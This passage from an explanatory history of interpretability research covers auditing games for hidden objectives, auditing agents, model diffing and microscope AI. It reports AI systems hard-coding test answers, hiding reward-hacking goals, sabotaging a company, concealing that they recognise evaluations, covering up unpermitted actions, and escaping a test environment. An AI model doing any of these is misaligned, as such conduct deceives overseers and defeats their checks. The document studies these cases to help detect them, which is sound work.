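2. They could design models deliberately, from an understanding of why they work.
3. People could give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers, as the Building Blocks article had proposed.
4. People could use a model as a microscope, reading the knowledge inside it without letting it act. Olah thought this was unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on the other three.

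### A second chance before release

Hubinger calls the first benefit a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. Before release, developers use every tool they have to check what the model learned. If it learned a dangerous proxy, as in the husky and snow example, they discard the model and try again. Ideally, they would also audit throughout development to find problems early.

How much this second chance is worth depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose an audit catches 80 percent of flawed models and never rejects a sound one, and the developer keeps training new models until one passes:

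| Trained models that are flawed | Passing models that are flawed | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 64% | 3.6 |

If a fifth of models are flawed, the audit removes about three quarters of the risk. If nine in ten are flawed, most models that pass are still flawed. The figures in the table also hold only if the audit works equally well at every attempt. A developer who adjusts the training after each failure is partly searching for a model that passes, and may find one with a flaw the audit can't detect.

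A later post, *Transparency and AGI safety*, extends the idea to reading all of a network's knowledge from its weights. With that ability, people might notice that a paperclip-making system was learning about biological weapons, and shut it down before it became good at making such weapons. The post acknowledges that researchers are nowhere near this kind of exact transparency.

### Designing models on purpose

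The second reason is that Olah expected a safety benefit if the field moved away from trial and error. He hoped that people who knew why a model worked would also know more about when it would fail.

The best example Olah could offer of understanding leading to a better model was the 2016 article on checkerboard patterns. A detector that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels more often than others if it is three pixels wide, but if it is four pixels wide, it covers every pixel twice, except at the edges. The same arithmetic applies to networks that generate images, where uneven coverage produces checkerboards in the output. Olah found it striking that this success had less to do with a benchmark than with getting models to do what people intended.

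He also expected a less direct benefit, which he explained with an analogy. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might not see any reason to worry about building a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer carefully analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis. Similarly, if developers normally understood part of their models, the parts they didn't understand might start to alarm them. This argument is more modest than the one for auditing because it holds even if the understanding is incomplete.

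Olah agreed that deliberate design would probably also speed up AI development. He thought the main question was whether it could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. If it could, AI would advance faster, but the field would also shift towards understanding its models, which he expected to help alignment more than the speed would hurt it. If it couldn't, neither effect would occur, but interpretability would still be useful for auditing. Olah thought deliberate design was so far behind that safety would benefit well before AI sped up.

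The field hasn't made this shift. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei still repeated Olah's remark that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. McGrath's plan for controlling what a model learns from its training data is closer to what Olah wanted, but it is recent.

### The auditing game

The Clarity team measured its progress on auditing with a game. One researcher alters a network, and another has to work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. In Hubinger's example, the altered network classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. If one test photograph in 1,000 contains both, the change lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which an inspector could easily overlook.

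Suppose the first researcher added a neuron that computes max(0, dog + cat − 4) and raises the "rifle" logit. Suppose also that each animal detector outputs 3 when its animal is in clear view. The neuron then outputs 2 when both animals are in clear view and zero when only a dog is, so attribution on a photograph of a dog wouldn't connect dogs with rifles. But an inspector who checked everything that feeds into the "rifle" logit would find a neuron with inputs from dog and cat detectors. The atlases didn't provide this kind of systematic search.

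Olah hoped that people who could reliably win the game would also catch alignment problems more reliably. The trojan benchmark described earlier was a similar test for image classifiers, and people did rather badly on it. In 2025, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played the game with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave the model an objective based on reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated without knowing the objective found it.

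Amodei, apparently describing the same exercise, wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. But the teams could also use other methods, so the result supports auditing in general more than it supports interpretability. Four teams are also too few to compare methods, and no team can repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

Anthropic researchers therefore built an AI agent to play instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. In one example, an agent's interpretability tools suggested that the model it was investigating recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked the model for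 travel advice about Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

Interpretability and a search tool for the training data were both key to the agents' wins, which is better evidence for Olah's view than the game with human players. However, Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, and an outside auditor might not have the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents given their written descriptions of activations could sometimes succeed without that data.

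In the larger AuditBench test, interpretability did less well. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator ordinary chat access to each model and added one tool at a time. The investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which had another model write many passages of plain text for the tested model to continue.

The five tools that used a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did three to four points worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool pushed a model's activations towards those of honest answers. This often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following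 them up.

Sometimes a tool produced the right clue, but the investigator didn't know how to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, only asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable model might have done better with the same evidence.

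Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, so the test is a fair match for the 2019 argument, which set aside models that actively deceive their inspectors. It provides little evidence about models that do.

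### Comparing models before and after training

Hubinger described a second project of the Clarity team, model diffing, the systematic comparison of models to see how their concepts differ. He thought it could let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. In the 2019 auditing game, the inspector had only the altered network. If the inspector also had the original, subtracting its weights from those of the altered network would show where the network had changed, but not what the change meant.

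Activation atlases couldn't do this because the atlases of two networks don't line up. A newer tool, the crosscoder, avoids the problem by learning one sparse dictionary for both models. Each entry stands for one concept and has two directions, one for each model. If an entry's direction in the original model has zero length, the concept appears to be new.

That appearance can be wrong. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse can shrink a direction to nothing even though the original model uses it. Suppose a concept contributes 0.2 to the original model's activations and 1 to those of the retrained model. In a simplified crosscoder, training picks the length u for each model that minimizes

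(b − u)² + λu

where b is the true contribution and λ is the price of using the entry. The best length is b − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the retrained model's direction has a length of 0.75 and the original's has a length of zero. An auditor would conclude that training had created a concept when it had only strengthened one.

A much simpler comparison can work surprisingly well. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) studied 33 language models retrained for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To exaggerate what this difference represented, they added it to the retrained model's activations. One model had developed a preference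 for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model brought up a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, so Minder and colleagues warned that narrowly retrained models may be unrealistic test cases. Their warning applies to the auditing games too, since a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to read from a model's activations than one that develops during ordinary training.

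Crosscoders have improved since then. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight to directions that differ between the two models, and tested the method on ten models retrained in narrow ways. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, and about as well as simpler methods that don't use them.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different designs, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which subtraction can't do. It uses 100 million pairs of activations from matching text. For concepts that seemed relevant to differences in behaviour, the researchers tested whether changing the activations changed what the model did. This is close to what the Clarity team wanted in 2019, but the methods still have their clearest successes on changes that researchers made deliberately.

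### A network as readable code

Olah's case assumed that very thorough interpretability is possible, which was an assumption many people in AI safety didn't share. He thought researchers could turn a neural network into code that people can understand, somewhat like reversing a compiler, which turns readable code into instructions for a machine. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He contrasted this with most interpretability research, which only approximates what a network does in particular cases.

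His main evidence was that networks seem to learn meaningful features. He thought people could inspect every neuron if they were willing to put in the effort. This is realistic for InceptionV1, whose main layers have about 5,700 channels. At ten minutes per channel, one person could look at all of them in about six months.

Language models have far more features. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. At ten minutes per feature, one person working full-time would need about 2,500 years to examine 30 million features and over 80,000 years to examine a billion. Anthropic uses AI systems to label the features instead, so an auditor also has to trust those systems.

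A list of features also leaves out how the features interact, so it isn't yet code. Researchers had worked out some of these interactions by 2025. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", which combines with "capital" to trigger "Austin". But researchers had found only a small number of such circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected models to contain millions.

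Two of the leading teams have since moved away from the full version of this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could try to solve directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change during 2026. These decisions suggest that researchers who know the problem well don't expect a complete translation soon enough to rely on it. They don't prove that Olah was wrong about what is possible, and Cammarata's recent work on neurons makes part of Olah's assumption look more plausible than it did a few years ago.

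### Would better models be easier to read?

Even if people can interpret today's networks, future ones might be harder to interpret. Olah liked to draw a curve of how he expected interpretability to change as models improved. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because each input has one coefficient that shows how much it affects the prediction. Somewhat more powerful models are harder to understand. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes.

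As models improved further, he expected their concepts to become clearer, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, the concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien, and the curve would turn down again. When asked where AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go far better than any person, would fall on the curve, he speculated that it had concepts human players lack. He hoped people could learn them with effort, and expected the effort to grow as models moved further down the curve.

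If the curve is right, auditing becomes easier as models approach AGI, and the tools stop working well soon afterwards. Hubinger thought this would still help a lot if progress was gradual. He also suspected that the curve's final drop came from assuming that people would interpret models unaided, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up.

In 2019 there was little evidence that more powerful models are easier to interpret. Olah had found that they tended to have clearer concepts, and gave the example that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. But those two networks also differ in design, and Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 suggest that design matters a great deal. The smaller versions used broader categories rather than confused ones, which counts against Olah's explanation for the messy part of the curve. Colin and colleagues also found that people understood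 the features of an ordinary image classifier better than those of the more general-purpose DINOv2.

Language models didn't fit the curve neatly either. Amodei recalled that when Anthropic's researchers first looked at them in 2021, a few neurons made sense right away but the vast majority were an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. The 2026 neuron studies give more reason for optimism about newer models.

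"Easier to read" can describe either the typical neuron or the model as a whole. Suppose that 10 percent of the 14,000 neurons per token were unclear in the smallest Gemma 3 model, but only 3 percent of the 286,000 in the largest. The typical neuron would be easier to understand in the larger model, but the number of unclear ones would rise from 1,400 to about 8,600, so the larger model would be harder for an auditor who has to check everything. Olah's curve seems to describe the clarity of individual concepts, and the evidence on that is mixed, while the amount of material to read has grown enormously.

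### From auditing to monitoring

By 2025, the argument for interpretability included a deadline. In his essay, Amodei compared the goal to an MRI scan that could detect a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan the model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. This closely resembles Olah's first reason. The big difference is that the 2019 argument set deceptive models aside, while Amodei made deception a main reason to look inside a model. He thought asking a model about its intentions was a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

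Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was less confident about the full "MRI for AI", though he bet strongly that it would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates it might well arrive before the MRI. He hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability, but even two extra years after 2027 would end before 2030. Amodei would probably reply that partial progress still helps, since he thought every advance made it easier to diagnose problems.

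In December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have misbehaved in serious ways, such as directing cyber exploits at real people and systems and trying to cover up actions that weren't allowed. Finding out why often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Such investigations start after something has gone wrong, whereas Olah's second chance was supposed to come before release.

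Lindsey also worries that people may be losing their simplest way of following a model's reasoning, which is to read what it writes while working on a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to monitor activations directly, both during training and in use.

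This gives interpretability a more specific purpose than it had in 2019, and some evidence suggests it can serve that purpose. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and checked these findings with independent methods. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so an auditor who read only its answers could have been too reassured.

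## Using a network as a microscope instead of an agent, from 2019

The fourth reason in Hubinger's 2019 post has a different aim from auditing. With microscope AI, people read a network to learn about the world instead of to find its faults. Developers would:

1. train a model to predict some large body of data
2. use interpretability tools to work out what it has learned
3. pass that knowledge to people, or to some automated procedure, to guide their decisions.

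According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah liked to explain the idea with Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence gets a translation and learns little about either language. A microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system had to acquire to translate.

Safety researchers already had names for other ways of using AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of a model trained on chemical structures and on whether each one became a useful drug. The same data could serve four kinds of system:

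| Kind of system | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses compounds and runs the trials | Set its goal |
| Tool | Scores compounds and displays the ranking | Choose which ones to test |
| Oracle | Answers questions, such as whether a compound will work | Decide whether to trust the answer |
| Microscope | Learns to predict which compounds work | Read the chemical patterns it relies on, then design the drugs |

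Tools and oracles overlap, and Hubinger's post treats them together as systems that are useful for their output. Suppose chemists can include or leave out each of 20 chemical groups, which gives 1,048,576 possible compounds, and a network has learned that a compound works if it contains groups A and B but not C. Used as an oracle, the network could be right about every compound without anyone learning this rule. A chemist who uses it as a microscope reads the rule inside the network, and can then remember it and combine it with other knowledge. A patient chemist could also find the rule by asking the oracle well-chosen questions, so for simple rules the two uses differ mostly in effort.

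The name "microscope AI" is easy to confuse with OpenAI Microscope, a collection of neuron visualizations that OpenAI put online in 2020 to help people study networks themselves. Users of microscope AI would study a network to learn about the subject it models.

### A telescope and a font tool

Olah credited Cammarata with the term "microscope AI" and wrote that Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea. But he had published a version of it in January 2015, five months before DeepDream. In *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015), an essay he wrote mostly as an intern at Google, he made maps of what networks had learned. For one map, his colleagues had trained a network to represent each English Wikipedia article as a vector by predicting which words appear in it. Olah plotted a random sample of the articles with t-SNE and found that a large share fell into a few topics,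 including sports, music and films. The size of the sports cluster surprised him until he realized that athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles.

That is a discovery about Wikipedia, made using the network as a tool. Olah compared this to using a telescope, where one learns something about the instrument, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars".

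Another map in the essay shows why this can be difficult. Olah plotted the vectors that a translation network produced for English sentences, and they grouped mainly by the sentences' first word. He suggested that the network may have emphasized that word because it was about to output the first French word. If so, the pattern reflects the network more than it reflects English. Anyone using a network as a microscope has to separate findings about the network from findings about its data, which requires understanding the network as well.

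The essay ends with a choice between AI as a black box and AI as "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind", and it doesn't mention safety.

Carter and Nielsen (2017) developed the second option in the Distill article *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They contrasted handing a problem to a computer, as if to an oracle, with using computers to give people new ways of thinking. Their main example was a font design tool. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to describe each letter with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 pixel values in its image. To make a font bolder, the tool averages the descriptions of some bold fonts, subtracts the average for fonts that aren't bold, and adds part of the difference to the font's description.

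When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it also moves the bar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the enclosed space open and the letter legible. Professional designers do this too, but nobody had programmed the rule into the tool. Carter and Nielsen noticed it by examining what the tool drew. They wanted future models to identify such principles and present them explicitly, but thought the field was a long way from that. The font tool is only partly a microscope, because it uses directions found inside the network but people still learn the principle from the output.

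They also warned that a model can learn prejudices from its data. Adding a "smile" direction to a picture of a face, for instance, could make the face look more feminine, because more of the women in the training photographs were smiling. Suppose 80 percent of the smiling faces and 40 percent of the others are women. If the two effects simply add up, the difference between the averages is

smile + (0.8 − 0.4) · g

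where g is the difference between women's and men's faces. Two fifths of that difference comes along with every smile. A scientist who read this direction as knowledge about smiling would be wrong, even though the direction describes the photographs accurately. Microscope AI has this problem wherever the data differ from the world, and Carter and Nielsen didn't know how anyone could make sure that an audit had found every such bias.

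Victor (2017), an interface designer whose thoughts on microscopes and telescopes Olah had quoted in 2015, read a draft of Carter and Nielsen's essay and told them he was opposed. In one sentence, the draft described research on augmenting human intelligence as competing with AI for money and talented people. One of his objections was that he couldn't think of historical examples of either. The published version kept that sentence and thanks him for valuable conversations and feedback.

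Carter and Nielsen wrote before the safety argument appeared, and their hopes were mostly about creativity and understanding. They wondered, for example, whether someone exploring a model trained on pre-cubist paintings could discover cubism.

### Where the safety would come from

Olah thought people in AI safety had accepted too easily that someone had to build agents, even though they often talked about avoiding a race to the bottom. He believed that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, could cause a much wider range of accidents than models that learn patterns in data.

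Some readers of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* weren't sure that microscope versus agent was the right distinction. One asked why researchers couldn't train an agent, leave it disconnected from everything and inspect what it had learned. Ofer thought "microscope" described how people use a model after training, so developers would still need a safe way to train it.

Steven Byrnes attributed the safety to a different feature, which is that the model doesn't predict the effects of its own outputs. Suppose a bank has a 20 percent chance of failing if a public forecast puts the risk at 10 percent, but a forecast of 90 percent would start a panic and raise the chance to 95 percent. The expected squared error is 0.17 for the 10 percent forecast and 0.05 for the 90 percent forecast. A system that chose its forecasts to be accurate, and took their effects into account, would issue the 90 percent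 forecast and make the bank more likely to fail. A model trained on an archive of past failures can't reduce its training error this way, because its predictions can't change past events.

Byrnes pointed out that agents can't have this feature, since a robot can't vacuum a floor without predicting what its motors will do, but an oracle could. On this view, a predictor's safety comes from how it works, and reading its internals is one reasonable way to get knowledge out of a safe one.

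Olah endorsed an explanation by a commenter called Gurkenglas, who wrote that developers must give an oracle some incentive to answer usefully, whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand". Ofer replied that training a predictor also rewards useful answers, such as which word comes next. Gurkenglas also proposed giving the model almost no information about the world, perhaps by training it only on an abstract game, so that it couldn't tailor an attack to humans. Byrnes thought this might make the model safer but much less useful, because it wouldn't understand what causes Alzheimer's disease. This trade-off seems hard to avoid, because the models from which people could learn the most about medicine or politics would also have learned a lot about people.

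Byrnes was also not certain that developers could train a predictor safely on real data. He had half-jokingly suggested running the training in an underground bunker on encrypted data, then cutting the power and digging up the computer to inspect it. He thought that even then, an ambitious misaligned system might have left traps on the hard drive to manipulate whoever read it.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) added a safeguard in which developers would use interpretability tools during training to check that the model was only predicting and not optimizing (roughly, searching for whatever best achieves some goal). If they found any optimization, they would stop. This avoids the problem of giving the model the right goal, because it isn't supposed to have one. However, the tools now have to rule out optimization as well as find knowledge, and success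 at finding knowledge is little evidence that they can rule out optimization. Researchers might learn a great deal of chemistry from a model and still overlook a planning process elsewhere in it.

Hubinger wasn't sure that prediction and optimization can be separated even in theory. A model that can answer "what is the best move for this player?" must be searching for good moves or doing something that approximates a search. He also cited Paul Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimization. The argument assumes an idealized predictor that no computer could run, so Hubinger considered it an open question whether the problem would occur in practice.

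Gwern had thought the danger of agent-like processes inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. This makes sense because people wrote much of that text, and people pursue goals. Researchers also usually have to run a model on examples to study it, so the model still runs even if they ignore its outputs.

### Why agents would probably win

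Olah mostly agreed with Gwern that agents would be more competitive. Gwern's simpler argument is economic. People usually want something done, and advice is a substitute for having it done. For example, a driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often prefer not to drive at all.

Keeping a person involved also limits how much faster AI can make a process. If people account for a share h of the time, then however fast the rest becomes, the whole process speeds up by a factor of at most

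1 / h

If human decisions take half the time, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. A microscope would often give a smaller speedup than a tool, because its users have to understand what they read and then do the job themselves.

People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams were increasingly winning because a human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

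Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and where to use computation. Suppose a drug starts working at one of 1,024 increasing doses. An experimenter who picks each test based on the last result can find the threshold in about 10 tests by repeatedly halving the range. Testing the doses in random order would take about 680 tests on average. A microscope that learns from a fixed dataset can't choose its tests. But scientists who learned something from the model could run a better experiment and retrain it, which would recover some of the advantage, though more slowly.

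Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, and with enough data it can learn when acting is unhelpful. This seems right about performance, but it doesn't show which of the two does more damage when something goes wrong with its training, and that was why Olah was interested in microscopes.

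Hubinger called performance perhaps the biggest uncertainty for the proposal. He thought microscopes were unlikely to help with fine motor control, or with small decisions too numerous to pay people to make. They might be enough for running a company or directing AI research, where a few decisions matter a lot and a human salary is a minor cost. A human decision-maker could even be worth more than an AI agent, for instance if other people find it easier to negotiate with a person. Hubinger took GPT-2's success as a sign that developers could afford to train powerful predictors, but nobody knew how much it would cost to extract what the predictors had learned.

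Olah still had some hope that more researchers might choose this route if the machine learning field came to value understanding. Hubinger's post adds that a coalition with a strong lead and very good interpretability tools might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time while it worked out how to align agents.

Neither condition has held so far, and companies have built agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand, as Gwern does. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend this. One example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

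### What people have learned from game-playing networks

Go seemed like a good early test, because programs had become far stronger than human players and anyone could download one. Daniel Filan discussed Go in a review he posted under Hubinger's article about a year later. People had changed how they played by studying the moves the programs recommended and the winning chances they calculated, which meant using the programs as oracles, in the terms used above. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program, although he couldn't tell whether anyone had tried very hard. Researchers didn't know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that people have fully worked out.

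A later result from chess was more encouraging. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and taught some of them to four top grandmasters. The team included McGrath, who later co-founded Goodfire, and Been Kim, who had co-written several of the papers criticizing heatmaps.

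They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one of AlphaZero's layers, and looked for the direction that minimizes

‖v‖₁, subject to v fitting the examples of the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small favours directions that involve few neurons. The examples could be sequences of positions as well as single ones, so a concept could describe a plan. To find these plans, the researchers used AlphaZero's look-ahead search as well as its network.

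They then discarded most concepts that people already knew or couldn't use. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable to another AI that didn't know it, and to help that AI with a related task. The researchers made puzzles from positions that illustrated the remaining concepts well.

In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters got better at finding moves like this after seeing AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and her co-authors found that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke with traditional principles, and suggested that human players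 decide too early which ideas are relevant to a position.

This is good evidence that a network can contain knowledge that experts lack but can learn. The study was small, though, and measured success by whether the players chose the same moves as AlphaZero, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

Schut and colleagues also used the internals to decide which positions to show, but the grandmasters learned from those positions and AlphaZero's moves, without being given a description of the direction v. The researchers acknowledged that communicating such concepts might need a new language, and avoided the problem by relying on the players' talent for generalizing from examples. This might not work in a field without a clear right answer, or with less gifted students.

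### From scientific use to a safety claim

Work on scientific models raises a similar question about what is new. Bladon and Bent's images from a model of brain activity, for example, matched what neuroscientists already knew about several regions. Recovering known facts is a sensible check, because a method that got them wrong would be useless for finding new ones, but it increases confidence in the method more than knowledge of the brain.

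The chess result is the stronger scientific evidence, but it fits the safety proposal rather awkwardly. AlphaZero, which learned by reinforcement learning to choose winning moves, is the kind of system that Olah hoped microscopes would replace. Its success as a source of knowledge supports the readers who asked whether a trained agent would do just as well. AlphaZero is harmless because its actions are chess moves, and reading its concepts didn't make it safer.

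The study also did not test whether people can do without the agent. The grandmasters improved, but nothing suggests that they came close to AlphaZero's strength. For microscope AI to reduce the risk from agents, people who have studied a model's internals would need to perform well enough that neither they nor their competitors feel pressure to let the model act. A fairer test would give one team an agent and another team only the knowledge inside a comparable model, then compare their results on a commercially important problem.

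The knowledge can also be dangerous in itself. Gwern notes that people could misuse even a safely confined oracle, and the same is true of a microscope. If a model had learned how to make a virus more contagious, a tool that explained this clearly would help someone planning an attack as much as someone designing a vaccine.

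## Doubts in the alignment community, from 2019

Many of the first critics of Olah's safety case already took the risks of advanced AI seriously. They commented under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. Most liked the programme but weren't sure it would work on the systems they feared, and some thought it might do harm. Olah and his colleague Gabriel Goh answered several of them.

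### From vision models to language models

Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, noticed that people seemed to judge the programme's prospects by how their own attempts had gone. Olah had made steady progress and saw no reason in principle why it should stop, while the researcher Jessica Taylor had made little and saw no reason in principle to expect success. Pace also quoted Paul Christiano's view that a few failed attempts are weak evidence of how hard a problem is, since people sometimes solve such problems after ten more years of work.

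Olah thought this was a fair account of his optimism, and he raised the standard objection himself: his progress was on vision models, and the approach might fail on models that use language, plan, learn by reinforcement or are much larger. He found this concern reasonable and accepted that the work could stall. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and he worried that critics were moving the goalposts. His first three years or so had included many false starts, such as visualizing very small networks. After DeepDream, he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool.

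The warning about moving the goalposts is fair to the researchers, but the safety goal was always more ambitious. Nobody feared that InceptionV1 would seek power, so understanding it helped with AGI safety only if the same approach would work on AGI.

Daniel Filan raised a different doubt in his later review of Hubinger's post. Even if a model uses concepts that people would find easy to understand, people may be unable to recover them from its neurons. Neuroscientists, for example, can't read all human concepts from the brain's wiring, though humans understand those concepts easily. By then the Clarity team had explained some circuits, but it had done so by inspecting weights and neurons manually, and Filan didn't expect that approach to scale.

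In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk he gave after moving to Anthropic, Olah (2023) had a good answer to the comparison with brains. He noted that researchers can record every neuron in a network without damaging it, and that they know the strength of every connection. They can also compute gradients through the whole network and give a colleague an exact copy.

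By the time of the talk, Anthropic's researchers had been testing the approach on language models for about two years. One of their clearest successes was the induction head, a component that continues repeated text. If a document mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and copies the token that followed it, "Lovelace". Most of a model's induction heads form in a short period of training, which causes a bump in its loss curve. Olah also cited evidence that a general version of this mechanism accounts for much of a model's ability to learn from the text in its context.

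The objection was right in other ways. Language models have attention heads and a residual stream, so researchers needed new units of analysis. Olah also found much more superposition in them than in vision models.

The first is that most features occur rarely. A single photograph contains many vertical edges, but a language model may contain information about Olah even if his name appears only once in 100 million tokens. At that rate, a researcher would have to search about 10 billion tokens to collect 100 examples.

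The other reason is how slowly importance falls from the most useful feature to the least. Suppose a layer has ten neurons. If each feature is half as important as the one before, the top ten account for 99.9 percent of the total importance, so leaving out the rest barely hurts performance. If there are 1,000 equally important features, any ten account for only 1 percent, so training strongly favors representing more than ten. Language is probably closer to the second case because there are so many things to know about.

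Olah worried more about superposition than about model size. He hoped that AI could automate the analysis of large models and that recurring structures would simplify it. But as long as features were in superposition, a rare one could always produce behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

Hendrycks and Hiscott collected some discouraging results from language models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In one, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but when they used a different dataset, quite different sentences activated it most. In another, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. The components explained less of the model's performance when the team slightly changed the task's format.

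The neuron studies of 2026 suggest that Olah may have been wrong to worry about superposition rather than model size. If most neurons in a language model have one main function, superposition is less of an obstacle there than he feared. But larger models still use far more neurons per token, so the part of the original objection about size has held up best.

### What a faithful translation would be

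Olah had compared full interpretability to turning a network into readable code. Commenting on Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked what it would mean for this code to be "faithful". Dai didn't see how the code could give exactly the same outputs as the network, because networks are continuous and programs like the Linux kernel are discrete. Dai also wasn't sure how it could capture just the important elements, and suggested trying the conversion on a toy network of about 100 neurons.

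Goh replied that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Exactly identical outputs are nearly impossible, if only because computers round numbers slightly differently. His working definition of a faithful translation was a readable network that could replace the original without losing accuracy. Researchers could round the weights and delete those that made no difference, but a simpler network that only approximated the original wouldn't count. He also didn't think numerical code was beyond human understanding, since people understand algorithms such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for matching points between images. The team was already attempting the translation on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

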